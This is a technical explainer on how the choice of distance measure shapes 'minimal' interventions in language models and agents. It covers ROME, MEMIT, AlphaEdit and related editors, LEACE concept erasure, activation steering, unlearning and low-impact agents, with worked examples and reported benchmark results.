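# How the choice of distance measure defines a minimal intervention in AI alignment

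## What it means to change a system as little as possible

A minimal intervention is a change to an AI system that meets a stated target and is as small as possible by some chosen measure. Researchers look for such changes when they want to correct one fact in a language model, weaken one behaviour, remove the effect of some training data, or have an agent finish a task without disrupting its surroundings. They measure change in several different ways, and which change counts as the smallest depends on the measure they choose.

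In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. They wanted the rest of its output, including text about other landmarks, to stay the same.

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector of numbers, and each layer transforms these vectors, largely by multiplying them by matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. The vectors passing between and within the layers are the activations, which vary with the input. The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token by raising *e* to the power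 of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a large change inside the model can have no effect on its output.

Meng and colleagues treated one weight matrix W, in a middle layer, as a lookup table. An activation that represents "Space Needle" serves as a key k\*, and multiplying it by W retrieves a value. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" and then replaces W with a matrix W′ for which W′k\* = v\*. Many matrices satisfy that equation. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the values retrieved for all the other keys, as measured by total squared error. It estimates the statistics of those keys from a sample of Wikipedia text.

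The general form of the problem is:

minimise D(new, reference), subject to a target constraint.

The target constraint is the condition the intervention must satisfy, here W′k\* = v\*. The reference point is what the changed system is compared with, here the original model. The distance measure D is any function that scores how far apart the two are.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) define steering an activation as finding the nearest activation with a chosen score on a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of the activation's entries that scores how strongly a concept is present. If "nearest" means straight-line distance, the answer is the usual recipe of adding a multiple of the probe vector to the activation. Park and colleagues see no reason why that should be the right distance, and their method, dual steering, replaces it with a distance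 between output probabilities. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write more bluntly in *FishBack*, "Which M to use is the entire question," where M is the matrix that defines distance.

### Five techniques with one form

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to some question. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) defines the task as updating a specific piece of factual knowledge while keeping irrelevant knowledge intact, so the definition itself requires the change to be small.

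Activation steering shifts a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector at one layer, without changing its weights. The aim is to change some concept, such as truthfulness or verb tense, by a given amount.

Concept erasure also changes activations, but its goal is to stop a classifier from detecting a concept in them. *LEACE* (2023) expresses this goal as zero covariance between the activations and the concept's label, and proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from beating a constant guess.

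Unlearning aims to remove what a model learned from one part of its training data, the forget set, while preserving its behaviour on the rest, the retain set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the term "unlearning" should apply only when success is judged against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set.

At each step, a low-impact agent takes an action, the state of its environment changes, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The designer looks for a policy that earns the reward while changing the environment as little as possible.

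Some of these methods are closely related. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of the erasure in *LEACE* if the activations have zero mean and unit covariance. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives a common steering recipe by minimising the average squared straight-line change while requiring activations with one value of a concept to end up with the same mean as activations with the other. The solution is to add the difference between the two means.

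Some methods weigh reaching the target against the size of the change, rather than requiring that the target be met. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give their agent a total reward of r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d is the deviation from the reference point, and β sets how heavily deviation is penalised. They consider an absolute ban on irreversible change too rigid, because it would stop an agent from ever making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Under the penalty, a slightly shorter route does not justify walking into a vase, but a large reward for making the omelette justifies breaking the eggs. The scale of the distance measure also matters under a penalty, because doubling every distance has the same effect as doubling β, whereas it changes nothing when the target is a strict constraint.

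### What is measured, against what, and averaged over what

Anyone who writes down D has made three choices, though papers often discuss only one of them.

Measuring how much a system changes requires choosing what to measure, such as weights, activations, output probabilities, or features of the world outside the model. Meng and colleagues use several of these in a single paper. ROME limits the error in retrieved values. In the step that finds v\*, it also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit moves it to Paris. Constrained fine-tuning, one of the methods they compare with ROME, limits how far any single weight may move. The need to choose is more obvious for agents. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that every action rearranges a vast number of atoms, so a useful measure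 has to pick out the changes that people care about. They also add a prediction model, which edits to a model do not need, because an agent must forecast the effects of an action before taking it.

The reference point is a separate matter. An editor compares the new model with the old one. For an agent the comparison might be with the state in which it started, or with a world in which it did nothing. Yoon and colleagues make the separation explicit in their definition of approximate unlearning, which requires the distance between the unlearned model and the retrained one to stay below a tolerance τ. They accept many distances, on parameters or on behaviour, and allow only one reference point. (Training is random, so strictly they compare distributions over models.)

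A researcher must also choose the inputs or states over which to average. Activations and output probabilities exist only for particular inputs, so a single number for the whole model requires a collection of text. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes editors like ROME as aiming to leave behaviour on "typical keys" as unchanged as possible, which leaves open which keys count as typical. According to *Moir* (2026), choosing the input distribution in such editors amounts to choosing the metric. A sample of encyclopedia text contains few of the keys that arise in computer code, so an edit can alter those keys while adding little to the measured change. Even a plain distance between weight matrices implies a choice of inputs, because the squared length of a weight change equals the average squared change in the layer's output over imaginary inputs spread equally in every direction.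 For agents, the average runs over states. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, averages the loss in how easily the agent can reach each state.

Two unlearning objectives both use KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, but with different reference models and inputs. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) includes a method that penalises divergence from the original model, averaged over the retain set. The ideal in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) is to minimise divergence from the retrained model, averaged over the forget set. These differences matter because the unchanged original model scores zero on the first measure but may score very badly on the second.

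### An example with two numbers

Suppose an intervention can change two numbers, by amounts d1 and d2, and the target is 2·d1 + d2 = 1, so changing the first number has twice the effect of changing the second by the same amount. Infinitely many pairs (d1, d2) meet the target, and which is smallest depends on the norm, the measure of a vector's length.

The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Squaring penalizes one large change more than two moderate ones, so the smallest change by this measure adjusts both numbers in proportion to how much each helps, which gives (0.4, 0.2).

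Under the sum-of-absolute-values norm, moving either number by one unit adds the same amount to the total, so the smallest change moves only the more effective number, which gives (0.5, 0). Lecture notes from NYU (2016) explain that the region within a given distance of zero is concentrated around the axes, and the line of permitted solutions tends to touch it there. This norm therefore favours changes that leave most entries at exactly zero.

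The largest-entry norm measures only the entry that moves most. Once one number has moved, moving the other by the same amount does not increase the norm, and the smallest change is (1/3, 1/3). Constrained fine-tuning applies this norm to weights, so it lets every weight in a layer move up to the limit. Naiff and Goel give an example that applies the norm to features of the world.

A weighted norm counts movement in some directions more heavily than in others. If squared movement in d1 counts nine times as much as squared movement in d2, the squared length is 9·d1² + d2². The smallest change is now (0.154, 0.692), and most of the required effect comes from d2, even though d2 has less effect per unit of change.

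| Norm to minimise | Best change (d1, d2) | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute values | Largest entry | Half the weighted squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.4, 0.2) | **0.447** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 |
| Sum of absolute values | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | **0.5** | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Largest entry | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.471 | 0.667 | **0.333** | 0.556 |
| Weighted | (0.154, 0.692) | 0.709 | 0.846 | 0.692 | **0.346** |

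All four changes reach the target exactly, and each is minimal by its own measure. If the nine-to-one weighting reflects how strongly the two numbers affect unrelated behaviour, the Euclidean change does more than twice as much damage as the weighted one, even though it is much shorter.

The smallest change under a weighted norm has a convenient formula that recurs across this literature. The target is qᵀd = b, where d is the change, q = (2, 1) and b = 1, and A is the diagonal matrix of the norm's weights, 9 and 1. Wang and colleagues derive the smallest change that meets the target as d = b·A⁻¹q / (qᵀA⁻¹q). Here A⁻¹q = (2/9, 1) and qᵀA⁻¹q = 13/9, so d = (2/13, 9/13), as in the table. Setting every weight to 1 gives the Euclidean answer.

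Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, gives the lowest attainable value of half the weighted squared length as b²/(2qᵀA⁻¹q), which is 9/26, or 0.346, in this example. For any other change that meets the target, the value is higher by half that change's squared weighted distance from the best one. For the Euclidean answer, this excess is 0.394, which brings the total to the 0.74 in the table.

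### KL divergence and the Fisher metric

Norms apply to vectors such as activations or weights. The usual measure for output probabilities is KL divergence. The divergence of Q from P, written KL(P‖Q), is the sum over all outcomes of P·ln(P/Q). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value.

If an original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and an edited model gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the KL divergence is 1.61 with the original model first and 0.64 with the edited model first. As the edit pushes the second token's probability closer to zero, KL with the original first grows without limit, while KL with the edited model first never exceeds 0.69. Park and colleagues explain that KL with the original first becomes very large when the edited model gives little probability to something the original made likely. With the edited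 model first, it becomes very large when the edited model gives high probability to something the original made unlikely. The retain-set penalty in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* puts the original model first, while Meng and colleagues put the edited model first in the term that keeps the model describing the Space Needle as a tower.

For small changes, the two orders of KL divergence approximately agree, and each is approximately half the square of a weighted norm. The weights come from the Fisher information matrix, and the resulting length is the Fisher metric. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) equivalently gives the distance between two very close distributions as the square root of twice their KL divergence.

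When a model chooses between two tokens and one has probability p, the Fisher metric weights a squared change in that token's score by p(1 − p). Raising the score by 0.2 when p = 0.5 produces a divergence of about 0.005. The same increase when p = 0.99 produces a divergence of about 0.0002, because the probability is already close to 1 and barely changes. A Euclidean norm on the scores would treat the two changes as equal in size.

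Wang and colleagues extend the Fisher metric to activations in the middle of a network by tracing how a small shift there passes through the remaining layers to the output. Picozzi tested the approximation on 11 models, using small shifts in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. The measured KL divergence was between 0.948 and 1.224 times the predicted value, with a median ratio of 1.000. At least for small shifts, then, a formula with no fitted constants gives a good estimate of how much an internal change will alter the output.

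Experiments on language models show the same pattern as the two-number example, but the size of the gap varies widely. The researchers measured side effects by KL divergence on tokens unrelated to the target, which favours the Fisher metric. Their results therefore show how far apart two "minimal" changes can be, but not which measure is right. Picozzi made 30 factual edits to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, once with the Fisher metric and once with the Euclidean norm, at matched strength. The Euclidean edits changed the probabilities of other tokens 10.57 times as much. Wang and colleagues steered verb forms and found a smaller gap. For the same change in the target concept, the Euclidean version of their method typically caused 1.3 times as much off-target divergence on GPT-2, 1.8 times as much on Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much on Qwen3-8B. The Fisher step had the lower divergence in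 70 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

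## The view that change should be measured in the weights

Model editors usually measure change in the weights because they alter the weights directly and the alteration lasts, with every later input passing through the edited matrix. Some editors leave the network frozen and keep new facts in added modules or an external memory, but *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* notes that these methods need extra components whenever the model runs. Another reason is that if only one matrix changes, a short formula gives exactly the smallest change that installs a new fact, and the same algebra gives its effect on that layer's output.

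### Keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. The second is the matrix W from the Space Needle example, which takes the key as input and outputs the value.

Meng and colleagues chose this matrix after a causal tracing experiment. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual prompts and added noise to the tokens that name the subject. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored activations one at a time to see which ones raised it again. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks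 contributed up to 6.6 points and the attention blocks only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks look up facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name. They compute the key for "Space Needle" by averaging the keys from 50 short random texts, each followed by the name, so that the edit does not depend on the preceding words.

### Deriving the ROME update

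Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* still makes this assumption in its 2026 account of such editors. Under this assumption, adding Δ to W raises the total squared error by exactly ‖ΔK‖². Nobody trains a language model by solving this least-squares problem, but ‖ΔK‖² is meaningful without the assumption because it is the total squared change in the layer's outputs on the stored keys.

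The matrix C = KKᵀ is proportional to the uncentred covariance of the keys. The penalty is the sum of dCdᵀ over the rows d of Δ, which is a squared norm weighted by C. A change to W of a given size is therefore penalised more in a direction that many long keys share than in one that few keys share.

The target constraint is Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. Each row of Δ now poses the same problem as the two-number example in the previous section, with C in place of A, k\* in place of q and one entry of r in place of b. The solution is

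Δ = r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Every row is a multiple of the same vector, hence the name "rank-one". With the earlier example's numbers, the formula gives the weighted answer, (0.154, 0.692). Replacing C with the identity matrix gives the Euclidean answer, (0.4, 0.2). Weighting the output entries would not change the formula.

### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, preserving old associations while memorising new ones. ROME imposes the new fact as an equality constraint, whereas MEMIT only penalises the squared error on it.

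Let K₁ hold the new keys, let R hold the gaps between their wanted and current values, and let C now be the average of kkᵀ over the old keys. MEMIT minimises the squared error on the new facts plus λ times the average squared change on the old keys, which gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single fact, this edit points in the same direction as ROME's but is shorter. If s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, MEMIT makes a fraction s/(s + λ) of the required change. In the two-number example s is 13/9, so λ = 1 produces 59 per cent of the change and λ = 10 only 13 per cent. A typical setting is λ = 15,000. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, this still allows about half the required change when s is at its average over the old keys, which equals the number of entries in a key (16,384).

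MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, because earlier research had found edits more robust when the weights moved less. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. The first takes a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each step because editing one layer alters the keys in the layers above. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the model gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6 per cent, compared with 27.0 before editing. When the researchers applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, the two figures were 21.0 and 0.9 per cent, and the sum of the edits was not small even though each one was minimal.

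### Making some directions free

MEMIT still trades old facts against new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove this trade-off by allowing edits only in directions in which the stored keys have almost no component. To find these directions, it collects keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and takes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ whose eigenvalues are near zero. It then builds a projection matrix P from these eigenvectors and applies ΔP instead of Δ. If PK₀ = 0, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ for any Δ, so the stored keys retrieve exactly what they did before.

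As a distance measure, this assigns infinite distance to movement in the protected directions and zero distance to movement in the others. In practice, Fang and colleagues also penalize movement in the remaining directions, with a small Euclidean term, ‖ΔP‖², that keeps the solution stable and a further term that protects the keys of earlier edits.

After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9 per cent on CounterFact, a set of false statements for editing methods to insert. MEMIT's rate was 65.7 per cent. On questions about similar subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same, AlphaEdit scored 67.9, more than 21 points below the unedited model's 89.5, and MEMIT scored 51.6. The theorem does not rule out this loss, because it covers the sampled keys in the edited layers, and these may not include a similar subject's key. Suresh and Hariharan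 (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores for AlphaEdit, 99.3 and 69.0. They found that performance held through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

In *EvoEdit*, Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the decline to the fixed projection. AlphaEdit computes P once, from the original keys, so it still treats some directions as free after its own edits have used them. EvoEdit removes the directions of each new batch of keys from P before the next edit. Lyu and colleagues prove that the updated projection protects every key so far, original or edited, if the method discards no small components. However, the number of free directions is finite, and each independent new key uses one up.

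### Knowledge leakage

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) questions whether any free directions exist. K₀K₀ᵀ typically has no eigenvalue equal to zero, so every direction overlaps at least slightly with some stored key. AlphaEdit gets its free directions by treating eigenvalues below a cutoff as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01, and Liu and colleagues use 0.02.

Liu and colleagues measure knowledge leakage as ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, where V₀ holds the values that the stored keys K₀ originally retrieved and Δ is the sum of all edits so far. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, leakage under AlphaEdit grew and was often higher than under MEMIT, which offers no guarantee against leakage.

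Suppose a direction has an eigenvalue of 0.005, low enough to count as free. Moving one row of W by one unit in that direction adds 0.005 to the squared leakage, which is negligible. If a thousand edits each move the row one unit the same way, the squared leakage is 0.005 × 1,000², or 5,000. Restricting edits to the free directions also makes them larger, because a key with only a small component in those directions needs a larger change in W to retrieve the same new value.

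AlphaEdit's higher leakage is less surprising given that leakage is the square root of the cost that ROME minimizes. For a single edit that reaches a given value, ROME's formula gives the smallest possible leakage, provided it uses the same sample of keys, so a projection can match that leakage but not reduce it.

BetaEdit keeps the projection, restores the charge for changes on K₀, and recomputes P every 1,000 edits to include the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on CounterFact with one fact per edit, counting a success only when the new answer was the model's most probable one:

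| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 300 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 300 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

The leakage explanation fits the results for Llama-3-8B better than those for GPT-J, where AlphaEdit still performs far better than MEMIT. Even on Llama-3-8B, leakage is probably only part of the explanation. When Liu and colleagues removed the leakage penalty from BetaEdit, success after 5,000 edits fell from 89.0 per cent to zero, but it also fell to zero when they kept the penalty and stopped using the projection to protect earlier edits.

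### Growing matrices

Long series of edits also have an effect that none of these measures captures directly. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied ROME, MEMIT and two other editors to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J for 2,000 edits each. The Frobenius norm of the edited matrices always rose. Ordinary fine-tuning also increases the norms of weight matrices, but it does so across the whole network, whereas an editor changes a few matrices and leaves the rest as they were. After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, activations in layer 40 had shrunk to about half their original length. Many activations had also shifted so far that classifiers trained to identify which layer an activation came from misclassified them.

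In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. MEMIT increased the norm of the edited matrices more than tenfold, and AlphaEdit doubled it. Each layer's output is added to a running total that all later layers take as input, so a layer whose output has a larger norm has more influence. After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers accounted for 85 per cent of the summed norms of all the layers' outputs. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", because the new facts prevail partly by outweighing the rest of the model.

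This can happen under a method that minimises change partly because of the reference point it uses. Sequential editing keeps each edit small relative to the matrix left by the previous edit, but the objective doesn't limit the total distance from the original matrix.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* works out the growth for the Euclidean version of ROME's update, in which C is the identity matrix:

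‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the one it replaces. In the paper's measurements, both lengths increased with the size of the matrix, and the new value's length increased faster. Each edit therefore makes the next one larger, and the matrix's norm grows roughly exponentially. The proposed remedy, norm-anchor scaling, keeps the direction of each new value but rescales its length to the typical length of new values in the original model, rather than in the latest edited version.

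On Llama-3-8B, with one CounterFact fact per edit, the remedy delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500 and AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to more than 21,000. After all 20,877 facts in the set, the success rates were:

| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | With norm anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0% | 66.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3% | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-J | 49.5% | 62.7% | 98.7% |

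An edit counts as successful here whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a ruined model scores about 50 per cent rather than zero. Anchoring did not weaken single edits much, and across 1,000 separate edits it slightly raised the overall scores of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit. It did not prevent off-target change. On Llama-3-8B, the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.8 per cent before editing to 60.4 per cent after the full series.

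### The rescaling objection

The main objection to measuring change in the weights is that the raw distance between two sets of weights does not determine how much the network's output differs. Consider a network with one hidden unit, y = w2·max(0, w1·x). The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, although they are 9.04 apart. Adding 0.1 to w2 raises the output by 10 per cent in the first network and doubles it in the second. In larger networks with this kind of unit, the weights at every hidden unit can be rescaled in the same way without changing the output, as can those in the feed-forward blocks of Llama 3.

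Researchers who edit weights can reply that they usually weight the squared change by C rather than using raw distance. The keys in the second network are ten times as long, so C is a hundred times as large. If x² averages 1 over the positive inputs and w2 is changed to double the output, the weighted squared change is 1² × 1 = 1 in the first network and 0.1² × 100 = 1 in the second. The scales also cancel when each unit of a large layer has its own scale. ROME and MEMIT edits therefore have the same effect on both versions of a network. Editing only the second matrix also helps, because the first matrix stays fixed and the keys do not change.

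Meng and colleagues' comparison gives some support to this reply. Constrained fine-tuning is a raw distance method, because it limits how far any single weight may move. On GPT-2 XL it inserted 99.1 per cent of CounterFact statements, but only 48.7 per cent of the edits survived rephrasing, and it scored 70.3 on neighbouring subjects. ROME scored 100, 96.4 and 75.4 on the same three measures. The methods also differ in how they find the new answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm.

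The reply does not apply to AlphaEdit, because its cutoff is a fixed number while the eigenvalues depend on the scale of the keys. If every key were multiplied by ten and W were divided by ten, the network would compute the same function, but an eigenvalue of 0.005 would become 0.5 and AlphaEdit would protect a direction it had previously left free. The Euclidean penalty on changes in the remaining directions also depends on this scale. Norm anchoring avoids the problem because it controls the length of the value, which is the same in both versions, and its standard is based on the model being edited.

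There is also evidence that raw distance can be useful despite the objection. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added a plain Frobenius penalty, ‖Δ‖², to MEMIT's objective. After 10,000 edits, the overall score, which combines edit success, rephrasing and neighbouring subjects, rose from 50.1 to 71.9 on Llama-3-8B and from 67.9 to 74.9 on Llama-2-7B. On GPT-2 XL it barely moved, from 74.2 to 74.5, and they found no comparable benefit from adding the penalty to AlphaEdit. The formula suggests that the penalty helps MEMIT because it applies equally in every direction, including those that the original objective barely penalises based on its sample of Wikipedia keys. This is a reason to distrust the estimate of C in those directions, but it does not make Euclidean distance the right measure of change. The best size for the penalty would still depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights.

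The rescaling objection does not apply to ROME and MEMIT because the quantity they minimize, ‖ΔK‖², is written in terms of a weight change but measures the squared change in one layer's output activations. It counts changes of the same size equally, whether later layers amplify them or are unaffected by them.

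## The view that change should be measured in the activations

Researchers who erase concepts or steer a model usually measure how far the activations move. The argument for this is that later layers receive only a layer's activations, so if those contain no trace of a concept, the rest of the model cannot use it. Concepts also seem to correspond to directions in activation space. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) lists refusal, truthfulness and gender among the concepts for which researchers have found such a direction. Removing a concept then becomes a linear algebra problem, and one version can be solved exactly with an affine map, which multiplies each activation vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. This map provably prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept, and no other affine map that does so moves the activations less on average.

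### Linear concept erasure

A linear classifier predicts the concept's label, Z, from a score wᵀx + b, where x is the activation. A concept is linearly erased when no linear classifier has a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss function, including the usual training losses.

*LEACE* proves the equivalence to zero covariance using the mean activation of each class. A linear classifier's average convex loss over a class is never lower than its loss at the class's mean activation. If all classes have the same mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than always outputting the score it gives to that mean. For a concept that is either present or absent, the covariance between x and Z equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two class means, where p is the share of examples with the concept, so the covariance is zero exactly when the means are equal.

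Earlier methods met this condition less reliably or moved the activations further than necessary. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction the classifier uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats. RLACE (2022) searches for a projection that defeats a classifier trained against it. Mean Projection (2022) takes a single step, deleting the direction of the difference between the class means, and spectral attribute removal (SAL, 2023) extends this to concepts with many classes. In the *LEACE* experiments on part-of-speech labels in BERT, an early language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the labels better than the best constant guess.

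### The LEACE formula

For activations with zero mean, LEACE (LEAst-squares Concept Erasure) solves

minimise E‖Px − x‖², subject to Cov(Px, Z) = 0,

where E is the average over the data and P is a matrix. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations and σ the covariance between the activations and a present-or-absent label. The solution has three steps:

1. Whiten the activations by multiplying them by Σ^(−1/2), so that they vary equally in every direction.
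2. Project out the direction Σ^(−1/2)σ, which is where the label's covariance now lies.
3. Unwhiten the result by multiplying it by Σ^(1/2).

Combining the steps and restoring the mean μ gives

x′ = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

The expression in square brackets is the best linear estimate, from x, of how far the label is from its average. LEACE subtracts a multiple of σ proportional to this estimate. ROME gives the same formula when applied to the identity matrix, with Σ in place of C, σ as the key and zero as its new value. Both methods minimise the average squared change in a set of output vectors, subject to a condition on the output for one input vector.

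An example in *LEACE* shows why whitening matters. Let x₁ and the label Z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + Z. Only x₂ correlates with the label, so an orthogonal projection sets x₂ to zero, which makes an average squared change of 2. For LEACE, σ = (0, 1) and Σ⁻¹σ = (−1, 1), so its estimate of the label is x₂ − x₁. Subtracting this estimate from x₂ gives (x₁, x₁), with an average squared change of 1. Both maps erase the label completely, but LEACE keeps the part of x₂ that x₁ can predict.

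*LEACE* proves that, among affine maps that erase a concept, the same map minimises the average of vᵀMv for every positive semidefinite matrix M, where v is the change in an activation. This holds because the problem splits into a separate one for each coordinate, and M only sets how much each counts. A researcher who erases a concept this way therefore does not need to choose M. The theorem does not cover non-affine maps or other kinds of norm, such as the largest-entry norm.

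LEACE reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers that predicted gender from BERT's representations of short biographies to chance. The accuracy of a separate classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

### The geometry hidden in ordinary steering

Additive steering replaces an activation h with h + αs, where s is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it, and α sets the strength. Every input receives the same shift. Affine steering replaces h with Ah + b, so the shift can depend on the activation. One common form deletes a concept by scaling s to length one and subtracting (sᵀh)s, the component of h along s.

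This is the form that *MidSteer* identifies with LEACE when activations have zero mean and unit covariance. Without those conditions, it still erases the concept because it removes the whole difference between the class means. However, it usually moves the activations further than LEACE does. In the example above, it sets x₂ to zero, and the measured change is 2. The two maps coincide only if s lies along a principal axis of the activations' covariance and the overall mean has no component along s. Anyone who uses the ordinary recipe as a minimal edit therefore assumes a particular geometry, usually without saying so.

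The *MidSteer* experiments on concept switching give some idea of how much harm the assumption does. Ordinary steering switches a concept by subtracting 2(sᵀh)s from the activation instead of (sᵀh)s. This reflects the activation, so that the concept's presence becomes its absence and vice versa. LEACE-Switch performs the same reflection in whitened coordinates, which makes it the smallest affine change that reverses the sign of the covariance. *MidSteer* tested both methods by turning horses into motorcycles in SDXL, an image generator, and they worked about equally well. It then measured how much each method changed pictures of other things, using Fréchet Inception Distance, a score of how much two sets of images differ. Ordinary steering changed pictures of cows by 42.7 and dogs by 28.6, while LEACE-Switch changed them by 25.2 and 20.8. However, ordinary steering changed pictures of legislators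 slightly less than LEACE-Switch did, by 24.6 compared with 28.2.

Both methods also turned motorcycles into horses, because a reflection works in both directions. MidSteer keeps the distance measure but changes the target constraint, so that after the edit the activations' covariance with the "horse" label must equal their original covariance with the "motorcycle" label. Pictures of motorcycles changed by only 12.7 under MidSteer, compared with more than 200 under the other two methods. In this test, choosing a bad target did far more damage than choosing a bad distance measure.

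The researchers tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in the language model Llama-2-7B. At the highest strength, ordinary steering slightly raised the toxicity score, from 0.371 to 0.380, and cut the score for expressing four unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. LEACE-Switch lowered toxicity to 0.346 and MidSteer lowered it to 0.281, and neither reduced the score for unrelated concepts.

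### Moving a whole distribution

All these methods control only average activations, but two sets of activations can have the same mean and differ in spread or shape. *Representation Surgery* therefore also derives an affine map that matches covariances. Transport-based steering is meant to match the entire distribution. The goal is a map that turns the distribution of activations without the concept into the distribution with it while moving activations as little as possible on average, usually measured by squared distance. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes this as a principled way to define the "least disruptive" transformation. When squared distance is used, the square root of the smallest possible average is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the distributions.

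In one dimension, the map that turns one distribution into another with the least average squared movement pairs their values in order. If the activations without the concept are 0, 1 and 2 and those with it are 4, 6 and 8, the map sends 0 to 4, 1 to 6 and 2 to 8, which is the affine map 2x + 4. Its average squared movement is 25.7. Additive steering adds the difference in means, 5, to each value, which gives 5, 6 and 7 and an average squared movement of 25. It moves the activations less because it matches only the mean of the target distribution. When the two distributions differ only by a shift, the two methods give the same map.

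Activations in a language model have thousands of dimensions, so finding the full map takes a lot of computation. AcT (2025), which Dixon and colleagues build on, fits a separate one-dimensional affine map to each entry of the activation, one layer at a time, in order. LinEAS (2026) fits all the layers together. Treating entries separately keeps the computation for steering low, but it leaves out how they vary together, which is the information LEACE used to halve the measured change in the example above.

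Dixon and colleagues question the default of counting every example of a concept equally in the target distribution. They estimate how much each example contributes to the model's representation of the concept and give the more influential ones more weight. Their method outperformed unweighted transport at suppressing toxicity, increasing truthfulness and making the model mention chosen objects. The size of the smallest change therefore depends on which texts a researcher chooses to represent the goal as well as on the distance measure.

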